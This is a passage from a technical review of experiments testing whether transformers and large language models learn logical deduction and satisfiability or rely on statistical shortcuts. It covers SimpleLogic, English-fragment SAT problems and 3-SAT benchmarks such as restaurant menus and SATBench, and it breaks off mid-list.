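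The BERT trained on the original data did worse on the balanced problems, scoring 88.3% at six steps instead of 95.5%. A BERT trained on the balanced data did better on label-priority problems, scoring 68.1% at six steps instead of 57.3%. It also did slightly better on the original rule-priority problems (97.0%), even though the number of rules was a useful clue there.

Zhang and colleagues conclude from the first of these drops that BERT must have been using the number of rules. It could instead have been using something that tends to rise with that number, such as how many rules conclude the query, because balancing one also weakens the other. Either would be a shortcut, but balancing the number of rules recovered only about 11 of the 38 points that BERT lost at six steps when the generator changed, so most of the failure has some other cause.

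Balancing several features at once takes far more sampling. Among rule-priority problems with 15 facts, 90.8% have provable queries, so $k$ is about 5.5. Among those that also have a branching factor between 2.65 and 2.75, the share is 97.5% and $k$ is 20. Requiring 58 rules as well raises the share to 99.1% and $k$ to 55.6. These figures are for a single combination of values, and other combinations may need a larger $k$. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all statistical features from the training data is infeasible.

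The formula, however, gives the amount of work needed to draw problems at random and throw most of them away. It takes less work to get an unprovable problem with 80 rules by taking a provable one and breaking its proof.

### Matched pairs, written steps and more layers

Vompa and Tammet did this for every problem in their training set. If the query is provable, their program removes rules or facts until it no longer is. It usually replaces each removed rule with another that has the same conclusion but doesn't complete the proof. If the query is unprovable, the program adds a rule that completes a proof and deletes another rule with the same conclusion. This gives every problem a matched partner and only doubles the amount of data. In the combined set, the correlation between the number of rules and the answer falls from 0.277 to 0.019. The number of rules whose conclusion is the query is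 still a clue to the answer, with a correlation of 0.131.

Vompa and Tammet also fixed a less obvious problem with the original data by balancing the number of forward-chaining rounds instead of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues had balanced steps, but for unprovable queries they counted them by searching backwards from the query. Forward chaining tends to stop deriving new facts early on these problems, so a network could use the number of rounds as a clue to the answer.

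Their networks were small transformers that learned from scratch. The problems consisted of symbols instead of English words, and each symbol had a label marking it as part of a fact, a condition, a conclusion or the query. All the training problems came from the rule-priority generator and took at most six steps. There were two more changes besides the matched pairs:

- Every token in the problem could draw on every other token, as in BERT. In many language models, a token can draw only on earlier ones.
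- The same network learned both to answer at once and to write out the forward chaining before answering. The written steps were hidden from the direct answer, so the network couldn't copy from them, but both tasks used the same weights.

Without any of the three changes, an eight-layer network that answered at once scored 87.9% on rule-priority problems and 56.8% on label-priority problems. BERT, which has a different design, had the same kind of gap. Adding only matched pairs lowered accuracy on rule-priority problems to 55.7% and barely changed accuracy on label-priority problems (58.2%). This is probably because the pairs made the shortcuts useless and the network, trained on answers alone, learned nothing to replace them.

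With all three changes, accuracy on label-priority problems rose to 85.7%. Learning to write out the steps helped most, adding 18.9 points on average across the combinations that Vompa and Tammet tried. Once the model wrote out the steps, the matched pairs helped too, and not just because they doubled the data. With the other two changes in place and the same amount of data, accuracy over three runs averaged 85.1% with pairs and 76.9% without.

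They then added layers. The table shows percentage accuracy on label-priority problems for answers given immediately ("direct") and answers given after written steps ("written").

| Layers | Direct, up to 6 steps | Written, up to 6 steps | Direct, 7–12 steps | Written, 7–12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 85.7 | 97.4 | 62.7 | 87.1 |
| 16 | 96.6 | 98.7 | 60.3 | 83.5 |
| 32 | 99.6 | 99.8 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
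| 64 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.8 | 98.3 |
| 128 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 93.2 | 98.3 |

For chains no longer than those in training, this closes the accuracy gap between the generators. The 128-layer network, trained only on rule-priority problems, scored 100.0% on label-priority problems of up to six steps without writing anything down. With rounding, that means at most three errors in 7,000 problems. It also scored 100.0% on problems from an altered label-priority generator like the one on which BERT had failed, and 98.9% on label-priority problems with up to 60 properties, twice the maximum in training.

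Other ways of adding capacity or training helped much less. An eight-layer network with four times as many attention heads, the units that determine which tokens draw on which, scored 90.6%. Training four times as long gave 87.2%.

More layers didn't help unless the network also learned to write out the steps. Without that training, networks with 8, 16 and 32 layers scored 65.6%, 53.9% and 61.6% on label-priority problems. Van den Broeck had predicted something like this in a talk. His slide on whether bigger transformers would solve the problem reads "No, already 99% accurate", presumably because a network that is almost always right in training has few errors left to learn from. That can't be the reason here, because the 32-layer network solved only 82.7% of problems from the generator it was trained on. It still had plenty of errors to learn from, but training on answers alone was not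 enough to correct them.

On chains of 7 to 12 steps, the 128-layer network was still less accurate when it answered directly (93.2%) than when it wrote out its steps (98.3%). Adding layers also didn't always help. A 96-layer network scored 77.8%, less than the 64-layer one, so the 93.2% may partly reflect a lucky run. When the problems were both longer and larger than in training, with up to 60 properties, the 128-layer network scored 78.0% directly and 83.0% with written steps. In principle, a network that writes out its steps can keep applying rules as long as necessary, but this one often made mistakes.

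On at least one other task, a model that writes out its steps can solve much longer chains than those it trained on. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) reports that a transformer trained on chains of at most four steps generalised to chains of up to eleven.

### Signs of forward chaining inside the network

Near-perfect direct answers could still come from a better shortcut, so Vompa and Tammet also used a probe, a method for reading information out of a network's internal vectors. Their probe takes a token's vector from some layer and feeds it to the network's own output stage, as if the network had to answer at that point. Because the vectors tend to rotate from layer to layer, the probe first rotates them back into line with the last layer. Many probes are small networks that need training and might learn to work out the answer themselves. That is less of a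 concern here because this probe has no classifier to train.

Vompa and Tammet applied the probe to every token in the problem and checked whether it correctly identified which properties were provable. Its accuracy rose with the number of layers, including for properties that are only intermediate steps toward the query. We would expect this if the network were doing forward chaining. A network that only counted features of the query would not need this information. However, the probe shows only that the information is present. To show that the network uses it, someone would have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

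The probe also shows at which layer the network arrives at its answer. In an eight-layer network, this depended on how many conditions the rules had. When every rule had one condition, the network usually settled on the answer to a problem with $\delta$ steps after about $\log_2 \delta$ layers, or three layers for six steps. That fits the method of merging rules into longer ones, which doubles their reach with each layer. When every rule had three conditions, the network needed about as many layers as there were steps, which fits forward chaining. It may therefore have learned some of both methods.

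Neither method explains why the networks needed so many layers. Zhang and colleagues' hand-built weights solve six-step problems with eight layers, but the networks needed 48 before the accuracy of direct answers on label-priority problems came within one point of that of written ones at every number of steps. Vompa and Tammet say they can't fully explain this. One possible reason is that an ordinary transformer has to learn the same operation separately in each layer. When they used a single layer eight times, accuracy on label-priority problems averaged 95.9%, compared with 89.1% for eight separate layers.

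On rule-priority problems, this looped network tended to reach its final answer in fewer passes than the problem had steps. Vompa and Tammet take this as a sign that it still used shortcuts there. But merging rules could also produce early answers, so the timing doesn't prove that the network used shortcuts.

### A result about one way of training

Zhang and colleagues conclude that their BERT had not learned to solve SimpleLogic problems in general, and nothing since has cast doubt on that. They also conclude that the result extends to other neural networks, and that learning to reason from data is hard because nobody can clean the data of statistical features. Vompa and Tammet's networks are good evidence against this broader conclusion. The networks learned from one generator and did almost perfectly on two others, even though their training data still contained some statistical features.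 Perfectly clean data therefore seems unnecessary, at least for chains of up to six steps.

But these networks had much more to learn from than BERT, which got only English sentences and a one-word answer. They saw a full derivation for every problem and labels marking which symbols were conditions and which were conclusions. When Vompa and Tammet trained their own networks on answers alone, those networks failed much as BERT had. So the original result seems to be about training a network only on randomly drawn problems and their answers. Such training has now failed with several transformer designs, which extends the result beyond BERT, but it is still far from covering neural networks in general.

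Changing the network can also help. In *Making Transformers Logical*, Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) restricted which tokens could draw on which, and found that this was often enough for near-perfect accuracy on kinds of true-or-false problems missing from training. They conclude that poor extrapolation in logic is not necessarily inherent to transformers.

Ordinary fine-tuning still gives poor results. Roy, M and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Reasoning Favors Encoders*, trained several existing models on 40,000 SimpleLogic-style problems with up to seven steps and tested them on problems with up to eleven. BERT scored 71% and Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model from Alibaba, scored 73%. When strings of random characters replaced the adjectives, which leaves the logic unchanged, the scores fell to 61% and 53%. GPT-5, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 100% on both versions with no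 training on the task. Claude Opus 4.1, a 2025 model from Anthropic, scored 93% with adjectives and about 65% with random strings.

Unlike BERT, GPT-5 can write a long chain of thought before it answers. Vompa and Tammet measured how much this matters by testing open models of about 30 billion parameters with and without a chain of thought. The best model, Qwen 3, answered more than 90% of the problems from each generator correctly when it could write out its steps. When the models had to answer immediately, their accuracy was close to chance on label-priority problems that required two or more reasoning steps.

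## Satisfiability of English sentences: training on easy and on hard problems

Forward chaining solves every SimpleLogic problem without guessing, but English can also express problems that require guessing. Richardson and Sabharwal, and also Schlegel and colleagues, trained networks on satisfiability problems written in a few fixed kinds of sentence, and varied only the difficulty of the problems. The networks in their main results were very small by present standards, with at most about 770 million weights, and answered without writing out steps. The experiments are still useful because the researchers knew exactly which logic problems the networks had trained on, which outsiders rarely know about a commercial model.

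### From random formulas to English rules

Richardson and Sabharwal start with a random 3-SAT formula and translate each clause into a sentence. In the simpler of their two versions, each variable is a food and each clause becomes an if-then rule. For example, the clause "not carrot or steak or apples" becomes "If carrot and not steak then apples". The rules are barely English, but one can read them as requirements for a recipe. The network has to predict whether any recipe meets them all.

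These problems have 5 to 12 foods and, near the satisfiability threshold, a little over four rules per food. After training on about 150,000 problems, T5-large, a version of T5 with 770 million weights, scored 93.4% on new ones. Its accuracy fell from 98.0% with 5 foods to 88.3% with 12.

The other version uses occupations and named people, as in "Every doctor who is not a philosopher is a baker" and "John is a doctor or a philosopher or not a baker". Each general rule applies to every named person, so a few occupations can produce up to 70 variables. T5 still scored 92.9% on the largest of these problems. Richardson and Sabharwal suggest that the network had learned some of the symmetry between a general rule and its instances. The large number of variables is a little misleading, though, because no sentence links two people. Each problem therefore splits into a separate problem for each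 person, with only five to eight variables.

### Training near the threshold

Richardson and Sabharwal trained T5 on ten-food problems drawn in three ways to see how much the choice of training problems matters. The table shows T5's percentage accuracy on problems with five to ten foods. "Easy" test problems are far from the threshold and "hard" ones are close to it.

| Training problems | Easy test problems | Hard test problems |
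|---|---|---|
| Far from the threshold ("biased") | 88.4 | 77.1 |
| From the whole range ("naive") | 89.7 | 78.7 |
| Near the threshold ("hard") | 92.4 | 86.4 |

Counting the rules and foods is enough to answer nearly every problem far from the threshold correctly, so training on those problems does little to make a network learn anything else. Some of the gain on hard problems may come from training on the same kind of problem, but that can't explain why training on hard problems also gave the best score on easy ones.

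The networks did much worse on larger problems. The T5 trained on problems with 5 to 12 foods scored 80.7% on hard problems with 20 foods, 72.7% with 30, 61.4% with 40 and 51.8% with 50, where guessing gives 50%. Richardson and Sabharwal conclude that such networks are still far from learning the underlying algorithms. The length of the text may explain part of the drop, since a problem with 50 foods has about 210 rules, four times as many as the longest training problems.

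Even on easy problems with 50 foods, the network scored only 59.1%, although counting the rules and foods would have answered most of them correctly. So the network had learned neither a general method of deduction nor a version of the counting shortcut that works at any size.

Richardson and Sabharwal also tested networks trained on RuleTaker on new problems, built from RuleTaker-style sentences and random 3-SAT formulas with five to seven variables. T5's accuracy fell from 97.5% on ordinary RuleTaker problems to 57.7% on the new ones, and RoBERTa's fell from 98.7% to 59.6%. These results show that the original test covered only an easy part of what RuleTaker's language can express. Many of the new problems require guesses, and even a network that had learned forward chaining perfectly would have failed on those, so the results don't show that the networks had failed to learn it.

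### Five fragments of English

Schlegel and colleagues started from fragments of English rather than from 3-SAT. Each fragment is a set of sentence patterns with precise meanings. The simplest extends Aristotle's syllogisms, and the others add verbs or relative clauses. For each fragment, they trained three language models (RoBERTa, XLNet and Electra) on 60,000 random problems of 15 to 30 sentences. The table gives the models' average accuracy on new problems from the same generator.

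| Fragment | Example | Complexity class | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with "non-" | Every non-artist is a beekeeper. | NLOGSPACE-complete | 76 |
| Verbs | Every artist chases some beekeeper. | NLOGSPACE-complete | 93 |
| Relative clauses | Every artist who is a dentist is a carpenter. | P-complete | 94 |
| Negated relative clauses | Every artist who is not a dentist is a carpenter. | NP-complete | 80 |
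| Verbs with "non-" | Every non-artist chases some beekeeper. | EXPTIME-complete | 74 |

A fragment's complexity class describes how hard its worst problems are. Problems in NLOGSPACE, the class that contains 2-SAT, need very little memory. By contrast, mathematicians have proved that no method can solve every problem in an EXPTIME-complete fragment in polynomial time.

Accuracy doesn't follow this order. One of the two simplest fragments has almost the lowest score. This is partly because the scores are averages, and XLNet did far worse than the other models on some fragments. On syllogisms with "non-", it scored 61% while RoBERTa scored 86%. A more general reason is that the hardest problems in a fragment may be extremely rare in a random sample.

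### Why contradictions stay short

In the syllogistic fragment, one can find contradictions by drawing arrows. "Every artist is a beekeeper" gives an arrow from "artist" to "beekeeper" and one from "non-beekeeper" to "non-artist", because anyone who is not a beekeeper can't be an artist. "Every beekeeper is a carpenter" adds an arrow from "beekeeper" to "carpenter", which completes a chain from "artist" to "carpenter". The sentence "Some artist is not a carpenter" contradicts these two sentences. Most contradictions in this fragment consist of a "some" sentence and a chain that rules it out.

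A rough count shows why longer problems don't have longer contradictions. Suppose a problem has $s$ sentences. With Schlegel and colleagues' settings, $0.8s$ of them are universal, which gives $1.6s$ arrows. There are $0.8s$ nouns, and so $1.6s$ starting points if we count "artist" and "non-artist" separately. That makes one arrow per starting point on average, so each starting point has on average one chain of any given length. The chance that this chain ends at the one place that would contradict a particular "some" sentence is about $1/(1.6s)$. There are $0.2s$ "some" sentences, so the expected number of contradictions with a chain of a given length is about

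$$0.2s \times \frac{1}{1.6s} = \frac{1}{8}.$$

The number of sentences cancels out, so a problem with 45 sentences has about as many very short contradictions as one with 15. A network can find these without following a long chain of inferences. This fits the finding that contradictions took about 3.5 sentences on average, regardless of the problem's length.

Schlegel and colleagues count even their lowest share of short proofs, 29%, as an overwhelming majority. They give this figure for syllogisms without "non-", a fragment they left out of their experiments, so the sentence probably contains a misprint. Proof length is also an imperfect measure of difficulty, because Vampire doesn't always find the shortest proof, and satisfiable problems have no proof of contradiction to measure.

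### Long proofs in training, short proofs in the test

Most randomly generated contradictory problems have short proofs, so Schlegel and colleagues built a separate training set by generating many problems and keeping only contradictory ones with proofs of at least 22 lines. They added an equal number of random satisfiable problems. They then compared networks trained on this set with networks trained on a set whose contradictory problems mostly had short proofs. The test problems were contradictory, with either short proofs (at most 12 lines) or long ones (at least 42).

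The table shows average percent accuracy. Three averages printed in the paper don't match its results for the individual networks, so the table gives recalculated values for those.

| Fragment | Trained on mostly short: satisfiable | Short proofs | Long proofs | Trained on long only: satisfiable | Short proofs | Long proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with "non-" | 61 | 98 | 84 | 57 | 68 | 100 |
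| Verbs | 87 | 99 | 74 | 89 | 61 | 94 |
| Relative clauses | 90 | 99 | 70 | 86 | 30 | 99 |
| Negated relative clauses | 75 | 90 | 42 | 50 | 61 | 96 |
| Verbs with "non-" | 58 | 98 | 70 | 52 | 72 | 73 |

Networks trained on mostly short proofs were on average 29 points less accurate on long proofs than on short ones. They could have applied the right procedure but had too few layers to finish it, or made more errors over more steps. This explanation is less plausible for the networks trained on long proofs. On problems with relative clauses, they recognised 99% of the contradictions with long proofs but only 30% of those with short ones, and a network that could follow a long chain of inferences should also be able to follow a short one.

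The scores on satisfiable problems also matter, because a network that always answered "unsatisfiable" would get 100% on contradictory problems. With negated relative clauses, the networks trained on long proofs could hardly distinguish short contradictions from satisfiable problems. They answered "unsatisfiable" for 61% of the short contradictions and 50% of the satisfiable problems.

Schlegel and colleagues may have created a new shortcut when they selected problems with long proofs, because they filtered only the contradictory problems in this training set. If problems with long proofs also have, for example, an unusual mix of sentence types, this mix predicts the answer "unsatisfiable". A network that relied on it would do well on problems with long proofs and badly on those with short ones, which matches the results.

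### Contradictions built to order

Schlegel and colleagues avoided this problem by constructing contradictions directly. For syllogisms, they built a contradictory chain of a chosen length and added random sentences, checking that these didn't create a shorter contradiction. To make a satisfiable problem, they reversed one arrow in the chain and checked that no contradiction remained. Both kinds of problem therefore look very similar.

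RoBERTa learned from these problems, but XLNet and Electra did not. After training on chains of two to six sentences, RoBERTa scored 96% on a test with chains of up to ten, so it appears to have learned a general method for following chains. On ordinary random problems from the same fragment, however, it scored only 54%, no better than always giving the more common answer.

Accuracy was also low in the opposite direction. The networks trained on random syllogisms averaged 65% on the constructed problems, and those trained on long proofs averaged 57%. RoBERTa did best on chains of two after training on random problems. After training on long proofs, it did best on chains of five, and its accuracy fell for both longer and shorter chains.

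Schlegel and colleagues compare the networks to a bad student of logic who appears to "learn the proofs" rather than the principles behind them. They mean that a network learns to recognise problems whose proofs resemble those in its training set. The peak at chains of five fits this well. A network that used the principle would do at least as well on shorter chains, and we would not expect one that only counted sentences to do best at a particular chain length.

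They also tested whether networks trained on one fragment could solve problems from another. RoBERTa trained on the fragment with verbs scored only 61% on syllogisms with "non-", although about 80% of the sentences in its training problems were syllogistic. They consider this hard to explain, but the training problems contained no nouns with "non-", so they lacked half of the patterns the network needed. A network trained on the fragment with both verbs and "non-", which is a fairer test, still scored only 70% on the syllogisms.

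### What sampling near the threshold leaves in place

About half of Schlegel and colleagues' ordinary random problems were satisfiable, so they were already the counterpart of 3-SAT problems near the threshold. Their contradictions were still short, and the networks failed when the proofs got longer, so sampling near the threshold is not enough to remove shortcuts.

Richardson and Sabharwal sampled mainly where 40% to 60% of formulas are satisfiable, which removes most of the information in one feature, the ratio of clauses to variables. Someone who knew only the ratio could still be right up to 60% of the time. Other features remain informative. For instance, a 3-SAT formula is easier to satisfy than others with the same ratio if most of its variables appear mainly with "not" or mainly without it, because giving each variable the value that makes its more common form true satisfies many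 clauses at once. A network could learn to measure this imbalance without searching for an assignment.

Training on hard problems helped with easy ones in Richardson and Sabharwal's experiment but hurt in Schlegel and colleagues', probably mainly because the two studies mean different things by "easy". Richardson and Sabharwal's easy problems are far from the threshold, where there are many clues to the answer. Schlegel and colleagues' easy problems have short proofs, and their filter removed every such proof from the hard training set. Richardson and Sabharwal's hard training problems come from near the threshold and can have contradictions of any length, so their network may have seen many short ones.

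NeuroSAT, which represents a formula as a graph of clauses and variables instead of as text, behaved like Richardson and Sabharwal's network. *Structure based SAT dataset for analysing GNN generalisation* (2025) tested NeuroSAT after training it on random 3-SAT formulas at a ratio of 4.7, which the paper treats as the hardest ratio. NeuroSAT was least accurate at that ratio and more accurate at ratios farther from it.

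Some researchers now use paired problems as well. *Neural Approaches to SAT Solving* (2025) trains networks both on 3-SAT formulas near the threshold and on pairs from another generator. It recommends the pairs for learning to predict satisfiability because their design makes superficial features much less useful.

### Later tests with richer sentences and larger models

Pratt-Hartmann, one of Schlegel's coauthors, went on to study more complex fragments. In *Natural Language Satisfiability*, Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro (2025) used experiments to locate the region near the threshold for each of five fragments. They then trained T5-large on 120,000 problems from each fragment, first on each fragment separately and then on all five together. The table shows its accuracy as a percentage.

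| What the fragment adds | Example | Trained on this fragment | Trained on all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syllogisms with "non-" | Some non-artist is not a beekeeper. | 88.3 | 86.7 |
| Relative clauses | Every artist who is not a musician is a writer. | 80.7 | 85.0 |
| Verbs | Every carpenter admires some writer. | 79.5 | 83.7 |
| Verbs in relative clauses | Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician. | 75.1 | 83.3 |
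| Pronouns | Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him. | 70.1 | 82.2 |

When T5 trained on one fragment at a time, accuracy fell as the complexity class rose, unlike in Schlegel and colleagues' study. But training on all five together reduced the gap between the simplest and the most complex fragment from 18 points to less than five, so the low score on the most complex fragment was not a fixed limit. Madusanka and colleagues suggest that many contradictions in the complex fragments depend mainly on simple sentences. They recognise that this casts doubt on how hard the problems are, even near the threshold.

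Accuracy again fell when problems had more nouns and verbs than those in training. On the syllogisms, it fell from 88.3% to 75.0% on slightly larger problems and to 71.3% on still larger ones.

Madusanka, Valentino and colleagues (2025), in *Unravelling the Logic*, moved to sentences with numbers and to networks with up to three billion weights. Suppose at most 25 doctors are artists, at most 35 non-doctors are artists, and at least 100 engineers are artists. The first two sentences allow at most 60 artists in total, so the third contradicts them. The largest network, Flan-T5-XL, trained on 130,000 such problems with 5 to 12 nouns and numbers from 10 to 50. It scored 89.4% on new problems of the same kind. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

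| Change to the test problems | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| New occupations | 86.5 |
| Symbols such as "P_1" in place of occupations | 73.9 |
| Numbers from 100 to 500 | 85.3 |
| Numbers from 1,000 to 5,000 | 83.5 |
| Numbers from 100 to 5,000 | 78.6 |
| 13 to 16 nouns | 78.4 |
| Added sentences about unrelated occupations | 72.1 |

Madusanka and colleagues suspect that the network compared numbers mainly by their first digits. This works quite well when all the numbers have the same length, as in training, but it can make 900 look larger than 1,000. That would explain why the widest range was the hardest for the network.

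The added sentences share no nouns with the original problem and don't contradict one another, so they can't affect the answer, yet they caused the largest drop. If half of the problems are satisfiable, the paper's two scores (accuracy and F1, which combines missed cases with false alarms) imply that the network recognised about 92% of the unsatisfiable problems but only 52% of the satisfiable ones. The irrelevant sentences made it report contradictions far too often. Length alone doesn't explain this bias, because problems with 13 to 16 nouns are also longer than those in training and didn't cause it.

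Smaller versions of Flan-T5 scored much lower overall, at 58.4% with 220 million weights and 72.2% with 770 million, but changes to the test problems affected them similarly. Greater size improved accuracy on familiar problems but did little to reduce sensitivity to these changes. Three billion weights is still small, so this trend may not continue in much larger models.

*Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning* (2025) comes closest to repeating Schlegel and colleagues' crossed design. It trained T5 and GPT models on syllogistic inferences, leaving out either the shortest or the longest. Models trained without the longest inferences handled them about as well as models trained on every length, but models trained without the shortest did poorly on them, and their accuracy fell steeply as the inferences got shorter. Short inferences are not difficult in themselves, since models trained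 on every length solved them almost perfectly.

Outside logic, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, trained seven models with 1 billion to 14 billion weights on questions about science, mathematics and other subjects. They sorted the questions into ten levels of difficulty by how well thousands of other models had answered them, trained on one level at a time, and tested on the rest. The models improved most at neighbouring levels, and less as the difference in difficulty grew. On some benchmarks, training on the hardest questions made a model worse at easy ones than it had been before training. These results suggest that the problem doesn't disappear with somewhat larger models. But they are weaker evidence about deduction than Schlegel and colleagues' experiments, because a question can be hard simply because it requires an obscure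 fact.

### Patterns missing from the training data

Schlegel and colleagues consider the objection that it is unfair to expect a statistical model to learn patterns that are not obviously present in its data. They reply that other researchers, including Clark and colleagues, seem to claim that these models can do so. That claim is a good reason to run the test, but it doesn't answer the objection.

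The objection has some force. In the training set with only long proofs, every answer fits both the rule "unsatisfiable if there is a contradiction" and the rule "unsatisfiable if there is a contradiction with a long proof". Similarly, the networks trained on RuleTaker had seen almost no problems that require guesses and dead ends, so they had little data from which to learn a search.

However, the objection only concerns why a network failed to learn the principle. A network that follows the rule about long proofs has not learned what makes a set of sentences unsatisfiable, even if nothing in its training could have taught it that. The objection is a reason not to conclude that networks of this kind can't learn the principle, since better data might have been enough.

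Some evidence suggests that supplying the missing patterns would help. RoBERTa trained only on constructed contradictions with verbs scored 48% on random problems from that fragment, and 88% when the training set also included constructed syllogisms. *Teaching Small Language Models to Learn Logic through Meta-Learning* (2025) supplied the patterns in another way, by training models to answer each question with the help of study examples in the input. Qwen-2.5 1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, scored 76.4% on inferences shorter than any in its training, and 91.8% when the study examples were also short.

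RoBERTa's score of 54% after training on constructed syllogisms is harder to excuse. Schlegel and colleagues say that the constructed problems covered every kind of contradiction in the fragment, and most contradictions in random problems fall within the same range of lengths. Still, every constructed problem contains one long chain, either intact or with one arrow reversed, so a network could learn to look only for this chain. But some wrong rule will fit any limited set of examples, so to learn logic from examples, a network has to favour the general rule over narrower ones that fit equally well, and these networks often did not.

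The training method may also affect how much the difficulty of the training problems matters. *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026) studied on-policy distillation, in which a model attempts problems and a stronger model corrects its attempts. Average scores after training on grade-school mathematics were within two points of those after training on very hard mathematics. Training on a mixture of difficulties generally led to higher scores than either.

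## General language models on harder and harder formulas

The experiments above require knowing what a network was trained on, so outsiders can't repeat them on commercial language models. Hazra and colleagues suspect that every model they tested had been trained on material about satisfiability, since the models used solver vocabulary as soon as they were given a formula.

Researchers test for shortcuts by varying the difficulty of the problems. A shortcut relies on a simple feature that predicts the answer, so a model that depends on shortcuts should fail on problems where no such feature exists, even if it has trained on similar ones. But a model that deduces with occasional mistakes will also do worse on problems that need more steps. We can therefore conclude little from a drop in accuracy until we know what else changed as the problems got harder.

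### A menu that has to please everyone

Hazra and colleagues turned about 5,000 random 3-SAT formulas into problems about ordering food at a restaurant. Each variable is a dish and each clause is a diner. If Jay likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie, his clause is "nachos or ratatouille or not pie", and he is satisfied if the order meets at least one of these preferences. The model has to list the dishes to order and the dishes to leave out, or return two empty lists if no order satisfies everyone. When a formula is satisfiable, the model therefore has to find a satisfying assignment and gets no credit for just guessing that one exists.

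The formulas had at most ten variables, with clause-to-variable ratios from 1 to 11. Four ordinary language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3) did well at low and high ratios, but their accuracy fell to about 10% near the satisfiability threshold. Adding three solved examples to the prompt made no difference there. The models probably didn't fail because they misread the menus. When Hazra and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo only to translate menus into formulas for a conventional solver, the model and solver together were right almost every time.

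DeepSeek R1 was more accurate near the threshold than the ordinary models were on easy formulas, and it was almost perfect on 2-SAT and Horn formulas. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the newest model in the study, also beat the ordinary models. Hazra and colleagues conclude that current models struggle where statistical shortcuts are unavailable, but that R1 shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning.

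### Fewer solutions to hit

A simpler explanation for the drop is that formulas near the threshold have few solutions. A random assignment satisfies $m$ clauses with probability $(7/8)^m$. Of the 1,024 possible assignments to ten variables, an average of about 71 satisfy a formula with 20 clauses, but only about 3 satisfy one with 43 clauses, which is close to the threshold.

This hurts the performance of any model that guesses, whatever its method. Suppose a model writes down a plausible assignment without searching further, and each clause has an independent 95% chance of being true. The table shows what this illustrative figure implies for satisfiable formulas with ten variables.

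| Clauses | Average number of solutions | A random assignment works | The 95% guesser succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 71 | 6.9% | 36% |
| 30 | 19 | 1.8% | 21% |
| 43 | 3.3 | 0.3% | 11% |

The guesser uses the same method in every row. Each added clause is another that its guess can fail to satisfy, but no shortcut stops working as the formulas approach the threshold. Some of the models' answers looked like this kind of guessing. In one, the model tallied how many people liked or disliked each dish and proposed ordering the popular ones.

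Well above the threshold, the right answer is almost always two empty lists, so a shortcut could help a lot. On long formulas, some models declared the problem unsatisfiable because it looked too complex. The recovery at high ratios is therefore better evidence of a shortcut than the drop near the threshold is.

A score of 10% is also strangely low, because a sizeable share of formulas near the threshold are unsatisfiable, and a model that always returned an empty list would probably have scored higher. The ordinary models must often have proposed orders that didn't work, which fits a general bias towards answering "satisfiable".

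Hazra and colleagues have data that bear on the two explanations. They plotted accuracy on satisfiable formulas against the share of assignments that satisfy the formula. For the ordinary models, accuracy rose with this share, both near the threshold and away from it, as we would expect if they were mostly guessing. R1's accuracy stayed about the same whatever the share, but it was still lower near the threshold. Something other than the number of solutions must therefore explain R1's drop, perhaps the longer searches.

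Hazra and colleagues stopped at ten variables. Adding variables without adding clauses would give a cleaner test, because a random assignment's chance of satisfying all $m$ clauses, $(7/8)^m$, doesn't depend on the number of variables. With 43 clauses, that chance is 0.3% for both ten and 20 variables. But with 20 variables, the ratio of clauses to variables is 2.15, far below the threshold, and a solver soon finds one of the roughly 3,400 solutions. If a model did about equally badly on both, that would suggest it was guessing. If it did much better with 20 variables, it would have to be doing something that works better farther from the threshold.

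### What R1 wrote

R1's written steps resembled a solver's. R1 looked for clauses with only one part left, and for variables that appear only with "not" or only without it. It started with the most frequent variables, worked out some consequences of a guess before committing to it, and returned to an earlier choice when it hit a contradiction. GPT-4o went through the clauses in order, making each one true, and gave up at the first one it couldn't satisfy.

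R1's orderly but unsuccessful search, mentioned earlier, was on a formula with ten variables and 30 clauses that GPT-4o also wrongly declared unsatisfiable. After several dead ends, R1 had made variable 7 true and variables 9 and 10 false, and was trying 4 as false. It then wrongly concluded that the clause "not 10 or 5 or 4" required 5 to be true. Because 10 was already false, the clause was true whatever the value of 5. This mistake probably kept R1 from finding a solution, since the branch contains one in which 1, 6 and 7 are true and the other variables are false. R1 later stopped with parts of the search unexplored.

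A search with occasional slips would often make this kind of mistake, while a model that only counted clauses would have no reason to. But the written steps alone don't prove what the network computed, and Hazra and colleagues don't count how many of R1's traces look like this. R1's search was less orderly on the menus than on the bare formulas, although the logic was the same.

### Stories with up to 50 conditions

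Wei, Wu and colleagues (2025) use longer problems in *SATBench*. They had GPT-4o turn 2,100 formulas into short stories, with one condition for each clause. In one story, musicians decide whether to play jazz or rock. The model being tested has to say, without using outside tools, whether all the conditions can hold together.

The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 97.6% on puzzles with 4 to 19 conditions and 78.0% on those with 31 to 50. The table shows accuracy on the longest puzzles, split by which of the two possible answers is correct.

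| Model | Satisfiable (%) | Unsatisfiable (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 18.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 82.5 | 42.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.4 | 83.6 |
| o4-mini | 91.1 | 65.0 |

o4-mini was far from guessing. It answered "unsatisfiable" for 65.0% of the unsatisfiable puzzles and 8.9% of the satisfiable ones. GPT-4o gave that answer for 18.9% of each kind, so its answers carried no information about whether a puzzle was satisfiable. Wei and colleagues describe o4-mini's 65.0% as close to the 50% that guessing would give, but the rate on unsatisfiable puzzles alone can't show whether a model is guessing.

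Across satisfiable puzzles of all lengths, o4-mini answered 95.0% correctly, but it gave both a correct answer and a valid assignment supporting it on only 73.2%, as judged by GPT-4o.

Wei and colleagues suggest that unsatisfiable puzzles are hard because a model may have to search through every assignment. Their own example of a contradiction needs no search at all. It has four conditions:

- Carol plays rock.
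- Bob doesn't play jazz, or Alice does.
- Alice doesn't play jazz.
- Carol doesn't play rock, or Bob plays jazz.

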